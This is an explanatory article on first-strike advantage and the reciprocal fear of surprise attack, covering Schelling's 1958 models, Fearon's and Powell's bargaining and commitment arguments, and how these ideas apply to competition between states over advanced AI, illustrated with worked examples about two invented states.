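# First-strike advantage and the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in AI competition

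## Preemption, prevention and the advantage of striking first

A first-strike advantage is how much better a side's prospects are if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. When the advantage is large, two governments that both prefer peace may still go to war, because each fears that the other will attack first, perhaps out of the same fear. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled this problem in 1958, when the concern was nuclear bombers and missiles, and called it the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Researchers now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could create the same pressure between states, either by helping attackers break into networks and find military targets, or by giving one country the prospect of a lead so large that its rivals are afraid to wait for it.

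### Three motives for an attack

Preemption means attacking in the belief that the other side is about to attack. Prevention means attacking when no enemy attack is imminent, because the other side will probably be stronger later. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo, Morgan and colleagues, 2006), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes preemption as wanting to strike first rather than second, and prevention as wanting to fight sooner rather than later. Its standard case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War, and its example of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak.

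Preemption and prevention are both offensive acts with defensive reasons. Predation, which is attack for gain, has no defensive reason, so a predator would attack even a neighbour it knew to be harmless. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects a preventive one.

An attack alone is weak evidence of the attacker's motive, as an invented example shows. Two states, Arlen and Boria, each have AI tools that find software flaws, and each has used them to plant hidden access in the other's military networks. Arlen is considering a strike that would shut down Boria's communications and radar for two days and lead to a short war. On a scale where lasting peace is worth 100 to Arlen, striking first is worth 70, because war harms even the side that starts it, and absorbing a similar strike from Boria is worth 30. Boria has no plan to attack and the balance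 of power is steady, so Arlen can expect peace if it does not strike. Because it values peace at 100 and striking first at only 70, it does not attack.

If Arlen's navy could also use those two days to seize a gas field off Boria's coast worth 40, the strike would rise in value to 110 and be worth more than peace. This would be predation, because Arlen is in no danger and would lose interest in striking if the field turned out to be empty.

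In another version of the example, there is no gas field, but Boria will replace its old software systems next year. Arlen will then lose its hidden access while Boria keeps its own. Boria will still not want a war, but it will be able to dictate terms on trade and borders, and peace on those terms is worth only 60 to Arlen. A strike this year, before the new systems are running, is still worth 70 to Arlen, and launching it would be prevention.

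In the final case, the balance is steady again, but Arlen's intelligence service reports an 80 per cent chance that Boria will launch its own strike tomorrow. Waiting now offers an 80 per cent chance of 30 and a 20 per cent chance of 100, which averages 44, while striking tonight is worth 70. Striking tonight would be preemption, although the same operators would type the same commands as before.

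In the preventive version, Arlen does not expect Boria ever to attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues more generally in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody in Washington expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the Gulf's oil would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on that oil. *Striking First* ties prevention more closely to an eventual enemy attack. Fearon's broader account matters for AI because a rival's lead might bring economic or political subordination without any military attack.

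According to *Striking First*, the decision to strike early depends on the size of the first-strike advantage and how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack. In the example, the advantage is 40, the gap between 70 and 30, and the break-even probability is about 43 per cent. Arlen does better to wait if it thinks an attack is less likely than that. A government may be uncertain because it lacks information about what its adversary intends, which is the usual problem with imminent threats, or because the future is not yet settled, which is the usual problem with distant ones. Better spying helps much more with the first problem than with the second.

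Boria may be making the same calculation. If it put its operators on alert only because it noticed that Arlen's were on alert, then Arlen's own alert accounts for part of its 80 per cent figure.

### A weapon that is hard to stop

Offence dominance is a state of technology in which attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. It does not imply a first-strike advantage, though people discussing AI and hacking often assume that it does.

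Suppose that Arlen and Boria both move their hacking tools, and the staff who run them, to separate machines with their own power supply. Neither has improved its defences, so a strike still blacks out the victim's communications and radar as easily as before, and offence is as dominant as ever. But the victim now hits back within the hour. The value of striking first falls to 50, because the attacker suffers too, and the value of absorbing the first blow rises to 45, because the victim can retaliate. The first-strike advantage shrinks from 40 to 5. Arlen would have to be 91 per cent sure of an attack before preemption became the better choice.

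The reverse is also possible. If network defenders can stop almost any intrusion when on alert but almost none when they expect nothing, defence is stronger on every day except the first, and a surprise attack on that day is worth a great deal.

Offence-defence theory is the hypothesis that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Stephen Van Evera, one of its main proponents, lists first-strike advantage among several causes of war that the theory explains, along with opportunistic expansion and expansion for safety. A first-strike advantage is therefore one possible consequence of easy conquest, and analysts have to check for it in each case. A shift towards offence also does not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best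 when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a small arsenal is enough to deter it. As the balance shifts towards offence, their welfare falls and then partly recovers.

Their separate machines gave Arlen and Boria a second-strike capability, the ability to do great damage in retaliation after being attacked. The classic example is a submarine with nuclear missiles, which an enemy cannot find in time to destroy. Fearon returned to the idea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on the contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. In Fearon's view, drone swarms run by an AGI would not make it safe to invade a state that could respond by wiping out a few of the invader's cities. Invading such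 a state would be a bad idea even if offence had the advantage on the battlefield.

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Bombers parked on an open airfield undermine it because their owner may lose them all by waiting, and the enemy knows to attack before they take off. Submarines at sea support it, since their owner loses nothing by waiting to find out whether an alarm was real.

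### Promises and knowledge

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff, neither can make that promise believable. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation elsewhere, but they don't help here because a man killed in the first betrayal cannot punish it later.

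Whether technology puts states in the gunslingers' position depends on what "offensive advantage" means. Fearon separates three senses:

- A state has better odds of winning if it attacks than if it defends.
- Fighting costs the attacker less than the defender, with the odds unchanged.
- Wars end more often in total victory or total defeat, and less often in stalemate.

Offensive advantages create the gunslingers' problem only when they improve the attacker's odds of winning. If attacking merely takes fewer resources, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war narrows, but no commitment problem arises. More extreme outcomes may even make war less likely, since a government that cares above all about survival will avoid risking total defeat. The claim that AI "favours the offence" is therefore little help in judging the danger of a first strike unless it is clear whether AI changes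 the attacker's odds, the resources an attack takes, or how extreme the outcomes are.

Prevention also involves a promise that nobody can enforce. Boria might swear not to exploit its new software next year, and might even mean it, but nobody will be able to hold it to its word when the time comes. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and in preemptive attacks that arise from first-strike advantages. Prevention and preemption therefore share much of their logic, though they differ in time horizon.

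Two sides have shared knowledge of a fact when both know it, and common knowledge when each also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Suppose that Arlen's spies have discovered Boria's separate machines and Boria's spies have discovered Arlen's. Both governments now know that a first strike would achieve very little. But Arlen does not know that Boria's spies succeeded, so it may fear that Boria still believes a disarming strike would work, and keep its forces on alert. Boria then has to guess what the alert means. An open exchange of inspectors, with both governments watching, would remove the doubt. Spying could not remove it, because each side keeps its spying secret.

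### How writers on AI use the words

Almost every strike on a rival's AI project that people discuss would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. The Royal Australian Air Force defines a preventive strike as one that keeps an adversary from acquiring the capability to attack, and a pre-emptive strike as one that responds to an obvious threat of attack. A data centre where a rival trains its next model is at most a capability still being developed.

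Many writers nonetheless call preventive action "pre-emptive". *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state develops superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It argues that the first state to get there may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, and that no earlier treaty could then bind it. This is a commitment problem about future power, and so a purely preventive case, like Boria's new software. The essay attributes essentially the same argument to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which states would disable any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) more accurately describes that plan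 as "preventive sabotage". The LessWrong essay also uses "common knowledge" loosely. It calls for more common knowledge about AI capabilities, but the well-placed spies it mentions could provide at most shared knowledge.

Usage of "preemptive" and "preventive" varies even within one book. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage defines a "preemptive war" as military action to keep another state from achieving or deploying AI capabilities that look like an intolerable future threat. Fearon's chapter also calls such attacks preemptive. In a third chapter, Karl Mueller, the lead author of *Striking First*, calls them preventive and reserves "preemptive" for an attack meant to come before the adversary's own. Burdette and Demelash also use "preventive" in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether states might fight to deny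 a rival the advantages of AGI or to secure those advantages for themselves, and the second motive can come close to predation.

The terms were used loosely before AI. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 spoke of preemption against threats that were not yet imminent, and *Striking First* had to separate preemption from prevention then. It also treats the two as ends of a continuum. Brundage describes a case somewhere in the middle, in which a state believes that its rival is close to an AI system that could instantly neutralise the state's nuclear deterrent. If the state expects the rival to attack as soon as the system works, there is little difference between a rival that will be stronger later and one that is about to attack. Most AI projects are nowhere near that point, and for them the distinction matters in practice because the two fears rest on different evidence. A government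 that fears an imminent attack looks for signs of preparation, such as forces moving or operators on alert, while one that fears a future shift in power has to rely on forecasts of what a technology will do and how its owner will behave.

The economics of technology races uses "preemption" differently, to mean moving before a competitor does. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies it to deploying AGI before a rival, even when the system is unsafe. Tan's central result is that the harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second, because the country that deployed the unsafe system and the country that held back would suffer equally. Only the prize for winning affects the choice. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the same incentive as the need to launch an unfinished AGI simply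 to stop the rival from launching one first.

In Tan's account, each side hurries because the other may hurry, as in the fear of surprise attack, but they are rushing to launch a product, not to attack. Tan's remedies are legal liability and sharing the prize, and neither has an obvious counterpart for a government that expects a missile attack within hours.

Information is a natural remedy for a fear of actual attack, and it would work in some versions of the invented example. If Arlen could see that Boria's operators were on alert only because they were nervous, its estimate of 80 per cent would fall sharply and it would lose its reason to strike. Information would not remove the motive created by Boria's plan to replace its software next year, because both governments already know about the plan, agree on how it will change the balance of power, and understand each other's wishes. Evidence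 about AI and war therefore has to distinguish motives to strike that better information would remove from those that would remain even if both sides were fully informed.

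## Schelling's model of two sides that fear surprise attack

Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on without end. Each man may fire in self-defence at someone who would only have fired in self-defence. RAND printed the paper, and it became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

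Business partners are in the same position if either could run off with the firm's money and each suspects that the other is thinking about it. So are gangsters under police pressure, who may kill a colleague to stop him from talking, and that danger gives the colleague a reason to talk. In all these cases, a temptation to move first that is too weak to cause an attack by itself seems able to grow with each round of suspicion until somebody acts. Schelling wanted to know whether this can happen to two players who calculate correctly and understand their situation, or only to people who panic.

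Schelling first tried listing probabilities for two sides, A and B: the chance that B wants to attack, the chance that B thinks A wants to, the chance that B thinks A thinks B wants to, and so on. This failed because each probability was a separate guess, unconnected to the one before. He needed a model in which a few starting numbers would determine all the later fears.

### The limit below which peace holds

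Arlen and Boria, the two states of the earlier example, can serve as the players. Each chooses whether to attack or wait, and the outcomes have these values:

- Peace is worth 1 to each side.
- A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker.
- The victim of a successful surprise attack gets −h.
- If both attack at once, neither achieves surprise and each gets 0.

The value h lies between 0 and 1, so even a successful surprise attack is worse than peace, and neither side has a predatory motive. The first-strike advantage is 2h, the difference between h and −h.

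Each side also has a probability P of attacking when it should not. Schelling leaves the cause open. A government might be irrational, it might secretly prefer war, or somebody might launch the bombers by mistake. Both sides know both values of P. Schelling asks whether the two governments' fear of each other will make an attack more likely than these known probabilities alone would.

Suppose that Arlen expects Boria to choose peace. There is still a probability P that Boria attacks anyway. If Arlen waits, it gets 1 with probability 1 − P and −h with probability P, an average of (1 − P) − Ph. If Arlen strikes, it achieves surprise with probability 1 − P and runs into Boria's own attack with probability P, an average of (1 − P)h. Waiting is better when

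(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h.

The right-hand side equals h − Ph, so Ph cancels and leaves 1 − P > h, or

**P < 1 − h.**

Arlen loses 1 − h if it starts a war that Boria was not going to start. When a successful surprise attack is nearly as good as peace, this loss is small, so even a slight danger that Boria will attack justifies striking first.

The original figures for Arlen and Boria fit this scheme if a simultaneous exchange is worth 50, midway between 70 for striking first and 30 for absorbing a strike. Rescaling so that 50 becomes 0 and peace becomes 1 gives h = 0.4 and a limit of 60 per cent. The earlier break-even probability was lower, about 43 per cent, because Arlen could strike tonight and be certain of striking before an attack planned for tomorrow. In this scheme, Boria's bombers may already have left when Arlen strikes.

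Schelling works through the case where h is 0.5, which makes the limit 0.5 as well. The table gives his results for two levels of danger and adds two rows for a more valuable surprise. When both sides choose to wait and have the same P, each side's gains from its own accidental attacks cancel its losses from the other's, so its average is the chance that neither attacks, (1 − P)².

| h | Limit (1 − h) | P on each side | Value if both choose to wait | Value of striking a side that has chosen to wait | Outcome |
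|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both attack and get 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | Both attack and get 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Both wait |

With h at 0.5 and a danger of 0.2, the players are in an assurance game, in which peace is the best reply to peace and attack is the best reply to attack. A danger of 0.8 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would do better if both waited. In the third row the danger is back at 0.2, but a change in weapons has made surprise more valuable and lowered the limit to 0.1. The two sides go to war, although neither government has become less rational or more accident-prone.

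### Why the fear does not multiply

The model does not produce the spiral that Schelling set out to find. Take the householder and the burglar, with h at 0.5, and suppose each knows there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will shoot for no good reason. That chance is too low to make the householder shoot first. The burglar can work this out, so he faces only the same basic 20 per cent danger, which is too low to make him shoot either. The householder can work that out too, and the figure stays at 20 per cent however many more rounds of "he thinks I think" the two men go through.

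If the basic chance were 60 per cent, the householder would shoot for that reason alone. The burglar, knowing this, would shoot too, and again the further rounds would change nothing. Schelling concludes that the likelihood of attack either stays at its basic level or becomes certain. Retellings often miss this. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a history of the idea of nuclear stability, quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis crediting Schelling with a one-round prisoner's dilemma. That account describes only what happens above the limit and omits the second half of the paper, where Schelling dropped the game and tried another approach.

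One dangerous side is enough to cause war. Suppose h is 0.5, Boria's P is 0.8 and Arlen's is 0.2. Arlen gets an average of −0.14 if both choose to wait and 0.10 if it strikes, so it strikes. Boria has little to fear from Arlen's accidents and would rather wait, which is worth 0.46 to it against 0.40 for attacking. But Boria can see that Arlen will strike, so it attacks too. Anticipation matters here because it brings in a side that had no reason of its own to fight. This takes only one step of anticipation, though, and once Boria's P is over the limit, it makes no difference whether Arlen's is 0 or 1.

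The outcome changes abruptly at the limit. If h is 0.5 and each side has a P of 0.49, both choose peace and each can expect 0.26. If P is 0.51, both attack and get nothing. A government that reduces the risk of accidents from 0.3 to 0.2 prevents some accidental wars but doesn't change either side's decision, whereas the same effort near the limit could prevent a deliberate war.

A risk too small to provoke an attack on its own can provoke one when it is repeated. Schelling also lets the players move in turn, with some chance of an unwarranted attack at each turn. A 5 per cent risk repeated over 14 turns adds up to 51 per cent, which is too much when h is 0.5. The player who moves first can foresee this and attacks at once. Spreading the same total risk over more turns makes no difference.

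These results also depend on Schelling's assumption that when both players can see that peace is the best outcome for both, each trusts the other to choose it. He admits that this becomes doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise, because one player may then strike just to be safe, or for fear that the other will. Little doubt is needed in the last row of the table, where Boria's basic danger is 5 per cent and the limit is 10 per cent. Arlen should strike in that case if it thinks there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that Boria will deliberately choose to attack. With h at 0.5 and a basic danger of 20 per cent, Arlen could tolerate a chance of up to 37.5 per cent.

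### A warning system that makes mistakes

Frightened people behave as Schelling first imagined. If the burglar sees the householder's hand shake, his own hand shakes more, and each becomes a little more likely to fire by accident. This happens because they are nervous; a rational player has no obvious reason to respond to bad news by becoming "somewhat more likely" to attack. Schelling notes that a committee might respond this way if its members differ in how much danger they will accept and chance affects who turns up to vote. A single rational government might also do so if it relies on a warning system.

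A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off a retaliation against an enemy that never attacked. Better equipment reduces both errors, but with given equipment a government can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If it orders its forces to respond to weaker evidence, they will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms.

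In Schelling's second model, each side chooses how sensitive to make its warning system. The system's reliability, R, is the probability that it detects a real attack in time to prevent surprise, and B is the probability that a false alarm sets off an attack. B rises with R. The total danger from each side combines B with A, a fixed probability that the side attacks for some other reason. Each government observes how likely the other is to attack and picks the combination of R and B that gives it the best result, but neither decides to start a war.

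Suppose that Boria makes its system more sensitive. Boria is now more likely to attack Arlen by mistake, and missing a warning would do Arlen great harm, so Arlen requires less evidence before responding. This makes Arlen more likely to act on a false alarm, which gives Boria a reason to make its system even more sensitive. Each response is sensible, and together they produce the rising danger that was missing from the first model.

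Schelling gave equations for this model but no worked numbers. Wilson supplies some, chosen for convenience and unrealistically high. The value of surprise is 0.4, there is no danger apart from false alarms, and the false-alarm risk B rises linearly from 0.4 for a system that detects nothing to 0.7 for one that detects everything. If both sides start at 0.4, Arlen's best choice is to raise its risk to 0.51. Boria's best reply is 0.58, Arlen's reply to that is 0.62, and Boria's next is 0.65. The steps keep shrinking, and both sides settle at about 0.68.

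At that point each side would detect about 92 per cent of real attacks, and neither can improve its position by changing its own settings. But peace survives only if neither side has a false alarm, so the average value to each has fallen from 0.36 with no warning at all to about 0.10. Each side has made itself safer against surprise by making the other less safe, and the harm to the other is larger than the gain. Schelling compares the two sides to manufacturers who harm each other through their production and don't count that harm as a cost.

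The process settles if the two sides' reactions are weak enough. Near 0.68, a rise of one percentage point in Boria's risk leads Arlen to raise its own by about 0.55 points. Boria then raises its risk by about another 0.3 points, Arlen's next increase is smaller still, and the initial one-point shock eventually adds about 1.4 points to Boria's risk. If each side instead raised its risk by 1.1 points for every point the other added, each round trip would enlarge the shock by a fifth, and the two risks would climb until they reached the limits of the equipment or one government preferred to attack outright. In general, the process settles if the product of the two reactions is less than 1.

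A side may react to the other's alert by becoming less sensitive. A more alert Boria is harder to surprise, so Arlen gains less from an attack launched by mistake. If this effect is strong enough, Boria's alert is calming because Arlen does better to require more evidence before responding.

Two governments that foresee the whole process can still end up in the bad outcome. In the version above, each treats the other's settings as fixed and is repeatedly surprised when they change. In another version, Schelling has both sides choose their settings once and at the same time, each knowing what equipment the other has but unable to see its settings. The point at which the gradual process settled is an equilibrium here too, because each side's choice there is the best reply to the other's.

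An agreement could help both sides. If they are equally dangerous for other reasons and must have identical warning systems, and h is below 1, their best agreement is to have no warning systems. But this would be hard to enforce. An inspector can count radar stations but cannot see how long a general will wait to be sure, or what risk he will accept in an emergency. Penalties for cheating would not help either, because the cheating might be discovered only when war broke out.

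### Paying for a rival's defences

Because the settings are hidden, Schelling suggests that the two sides work on things they can observe, such as the quality of each other's warning equipment and their own ability to attack by surprise.

In the first model, an attack on an unprepared side always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability Q, and that otherwise the victim reacts in time and each side gets 0. The average value of trying a surprise attack is then Qh, and an unready victim can expect −Qh. These replace h and −h throughout the earlier calculation, and the limit becomes

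**P < 1 − Qh.**

In the earlier case, where h is 0.9 and the danger is 0.2, both sides go to war. If each side's chance of achieving surprise falls to a half, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.55. Both sides then choose to wait, and each can expect 0.64 instead of nothing. The formula also covers governments that would rather win a war than live in peace. If victory is worth 1.5 but surprise succeeds only half the time, peace holds as long as the danger stays below 0.25.

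A side can gain from such a change even if it affects only that side's own ability to attack. Let h be 0.5, Arlen's P 0.2 and Boria's 0.6. Arlen does better to strike, at 0.20, than to wait, at 0.12. Boria knows this and attacks as well, so both get 0. Now suppose Arlen moves its forces to bases from which they could never reach Boria unseen. Striking is now worth nothing to Arlen, while waiting is still worth 0.08. Boria can see that Arlen has no reason to attack, so it waits too. Arlen gets 0.08 instead of 0 by giving up its own ability to surprise Boria, even though the danger came from Boria. Boria has to be able to see the change, or it will keep expecting an attack.

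Arlen could get a similar result by paying for better radar in Boria, which would also reduce Arlen's chance of surprising Boria. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a private padlock on the firm's vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

Better radar, unlike greater sensitivity, need not mean more false alarms. But Schelling warns that some improvements would lead a side to readjust its settings in a way that gave it more false alarms than before.

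The next chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* applies the idea to disarmament. President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal of 1955 would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other from the air. Schelling thought its purpose was partly to reassure the other side, since a country that is not planning a surprise attack has good reason to let its enemy see that. He also argued that a country might prefer not to have some military capabilities. Both arguments recur in modern proposals for reducing the incentive to strike first.

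### Keynesian economics and the idea of stability

According to Wilson, Schelling took his test for whether the two sides' risks settle from economics. He had trained in the 1940s as a follower of John Maynard Keynes and had spent years building models in which national income and total spending push each other up or down. These models centered on the multiplier. When a firm invests, the people it pays spend part of the money, their suppliers spend part of that, and total income rises by more than the original investment. The process settles if each round of spending is smaller than the last. Schelling had often tested for this by drawing two curves and checking which crossed the other from below, and in 1958 he used the same test for two false-alarm risks.

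Some of the wording also matches. In a 1946 article on wages, Schelling called an economic system without a finite multiplier "explosive", and in the 1958 paper he described the system of two adjusting enemies as "stable or explosive". This evidence is circumstantial, and Schelling, who corresponded with Wilson before his death in 2016, never saw a connection. But the test is the same, and Wilson can show where Schelling learned it.

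Wilson also takes "stability" in the original paper to mean only that two risks which affect each other settle at some level. That level can be very high, as in Wilson's example, where it is 0.68, so a system can be stable in this sense and still be likely to end in war. Strategists now usually take stability to mean that both sides have a second-strike capability. Schelling wrote the paper in London in early 1958, apparently without knowing about the work on protecting bombers that Albert Wohlstetter and others were doing at RAND. His conclusion that both sides might do best without any warning systems contradicted everything RAND was recommending.

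The two meanings of stability merged within months. Wohlstetter had argued for years that a balance of terror would not last without effort. After Schelling's paper circulated at RAND, Wohlstetter began to mention stability in his notes. In a draft from September 1958 he called the balance "unstable", crossed the word out, and then wrote that a "stable equilibrium" would take great ingenuity. By December, Schelling, now at RAND, had adopted Wohlstetter's idea in return, writing that a balance is stable when neither side can, by attacking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. That definition appears in *The Strategy of Conflict* directly after the chapter that uses the word differently.

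Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, reports that historians disagree about whether Schelling, Wohlstetter or their colleague Bernard Brodie had the idea first. The disagreement may come partly from terminology, since protecting one's weapons and analysing how two risks interact were separate ideas until 1958.

### What the models leave out

Both models begin with two sides that want to avoid war, know how the danger arises, and have no territorial dispute or demands on each other. Gavin argues that this reflects a mistaken view of history. In his account, strategists of the 1950s saw Pearl Harbor as a bolt from the blue and the First World War as an accident of military timetables, when both grew out of political conflicts that the governments understood. If he is right, P depends on what the two sides are demanding from each other, and a diplomatic concession might lower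 it more than new radar would.

Schelling sometimes wanted to use the risk of war rather than reduce it. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, he advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of general war. Wilson traces Schelling's confidence to the Keynesian belief that a stable system can absorb a shock. In the first model, however, a shock that pushes P above the limit makes both sides attack. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official during the crisis, made much the same objection in a later interview that Gavin quotes. He said that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first would answer with twelve, until somebody decided to seek the advantage of a first strike.

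Schelling points out several simplifications. The models allow for a burglar who shoots when he shouldn't, but not for one who has forgotten to load his gun, a possibility that would make everyone calmer. The second model assumes that an attack launched after a false alarm is as likely to achieve surprise as a planned one. Adding a third party makes agreement harder. Two night watchmen in the same building would be safer from each other if both were slower to shoot, but neither will want to be slow if a burglar may also be there. A third country might also stage an incident to make two others fight.

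The most important assumption is that both sides know P. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) drops it, and the fear then spreads just as Schelling first imagined. In its model, each of two leaders knows his own cost of attacking but can only guess at the other's. Suppose that the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, that attacking a peaceful rival brings a gain of 1, and that staying peaceful while the rival attacks brings a loss of 10. One leader in nine has a cost below 1 and will attack whatever he expects his rival to do.

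A leader with a cost of 1.5 would keep the peace with a rival he could trust. But he has a one-in-nine chance of facing an aggressor, so waiting loses him 1.11 on average, while attacking loses him only 0.61. He therefore attacks, as does everyone else with a cost below 2. Now two leaders in nine will attack, which is enough to make everyone with a cost below 3 attack too. The same reasoning repeats at higher costs until every leader attacks, including those who find war almost as abhorrent as possible.

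In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear can spread because there is always a player only slightly more peaceful than the last one it drove to act aggressively. The calculating players in Schelling's game are all alike and know it, so a danger too small to make one of them aggressive will not make any of them aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström call their result the Hobbesian trap or "Schelling's dilemma", although Schelling's game does not produce it. Their earlier paper *Arms Races and Negotiations* found that even a tiny chance of facing a committed aggressor can make an arms race certain.

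Some leaders may hate war so much that they would not attack even if they were sure the other side was about to, and their presence limits how far the fear spreads. If costs in the example run from 0 to 12, leaders with costs above 10 never attack. The fear then spreads only to leaders with costs up to 4, so a third of leaders attack, compared with the one in twelve who would have attacked whatever they expected the other side to do.

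## What shared knowledge can and cannot prevent: bargaining and coordination models

In Fearon's example, two gunslingers know each other's strength and motives. Fearon assumes this to see whether the lack of a sheriff could cause a fight by itself.

Repeated dealings cannot stop the gunslingers from betraying each other, because a dead man cannot retaliate. A grocer might gain 50 by cheating a supplier once and then lose 2 a week in trade. Honesty is therefore more profitable if the grocer expects to stay in business for more than 25 weeks, and its advantage grows the longer the grocer expects to stay. A longer future doesn't help the gunslingers in the same way, because it makes peace more valuable but also gives the survivor of a shooting more years without a rival.

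### When no division is safe

Unlike the gunslingers, states can adjust what each side gets for keeping the peace. Suppose Arlen and Boria both claim a stretch of seabed worth 1. In peacetime Arlen holds a share x and Boria holds the rest. If they fight, the winner takes everything. Arlen wins with probability f if it attacks first and with probability s if Boria attacks first. Whoever wins, war does damage worth a to Arlen and b to Boria.

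Arlen can expect f − a from attacking, so it keeps the peace only if its share is at least that large. Boria wins with probability 1 − s when it attacks first, so it needs a share of at least 1 − s − b, which leaves Arlen at most s + b. A division that neither side wants to overturn must therefore satisfy

f − a ≤ x ≤ s + b.

No such division exists when

**f − s > a + b.**

The first-strike advantage is the difference between a side's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if it is attacked first. If this advantage is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division is self-enforcing, because at least one side would do better by attacking.

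Suppose Arlen's chance of winning is 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if Boria does, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 0.15 of the seabed's value by fighting. Each side then needs at least 0.55 of the seabed to prefer peace to attacking first, and the two shares add up to more than the whole. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, each side needs only 0.45, so neither gains by attacking under any division that gives Arlen between 0.45 and 0.55. Better intelligence would not prevent war in the first case, because both governments already have the correct figures.

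Fearon's three senses of offensive advantage, described earlier, affect this range differently. The first is that attacking improves the odds of winning. If whoever moves first has a 70 per cent chance of victory, each government can expect that chance by attacking first, and the two expectations add up to 140 per cent of the prize.

Lower losses from attacking cannot cause this on their own. Suppose that the odds are even whoever starts, but an attacker's losses are only 0.05. Each side then needs 0.45, so the range of safe divisions is again 0.45 to 0.55. With losses of 0.15, it would be 0.35 to 0.65. Lower losses narrow the range, but they cannot close it while they remain above zero, because the two sides' chances of winning still add up to 1.

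More decisive wars can even widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. A government that cares mainly about survival might value half the seabed at 0.8, all of it at 1 and none of it at 0. Before costs, a war likely to end in stalemate, with each side keeping half, is worth 0.8 to that government. A war with even odds of total victory or total defeat is worth only 0.5, so the government will accept a worse peace to avoid it.

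Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages ever eliminate the bargaining range. Leaders would have to believe that one side would always attack, however they settled their disputes. He finds that even the governments of July 1914 did not reason this way, and they had until then lived at peace with the same weapons. This argument is weaker for a technology that changes quickly, because years of peace with old weapons are little evidence about a new advantage.

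In Fearon's view, first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing the range of possible deals. One such cause is a prize that is hard to divide. Suppose the seabed consists of two gas fields, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and neither side can share a field or pay for one. With no first-strike advantage and war costs of 0.15 each, Arlen could take either field, since both values lie between 0.35 and 0.65. If whoever strikes first has a 0.6 chance of winning, the range shrinks to 0.45–0.55, and neither field's value falls within it.

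A narrow range also leaves less room for error. Suppose Arlen overestimates Boria's cost of war, which is actually 0.05. Boria would still accept an equal split if there were no first-strike advantage. But if a side's chance of winning is 0.6 when it strikes first and 0.4 when it strikes second, Boria expects 0.55 from attacking first, so Arlen's seemingly reasonable offer of half leads to war.

A government may also have to hide the facts that would produce a deal. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much more than Russia's about the strength of the Japanese army and about Russian weaknesses in north-east Asia. If Russia's leaders had known this too, they might have made the concessions Japan wanted. But they had no reason to believe a bare claim of Japanese strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them prepare. Arlen has the same problem with its hidden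 access to Boria's military networks. Showing Boria the access would prove Arlen's strength, but Boria would then close it.

### Waiting as a loss of power

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* shows that even when no division is safe, there is always a deal that both sides would prefer to war, as long as fighting causes losses. For example, Arlen and Boria could toss a coin for the whole seabed. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a war at even odds, and neither would lose the 0.15 from fighting, but the loser of the toss could still attack.

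Powell compares this to a contract dispute between two firms. Both prefer binding arbitration to an expensive lawsuit if each has about the same chance of winning either way. But arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway. Powell draws the same conclusion about prizes that can't be divided, since a lottery could settle those disputes too if both sides were bound by the result.

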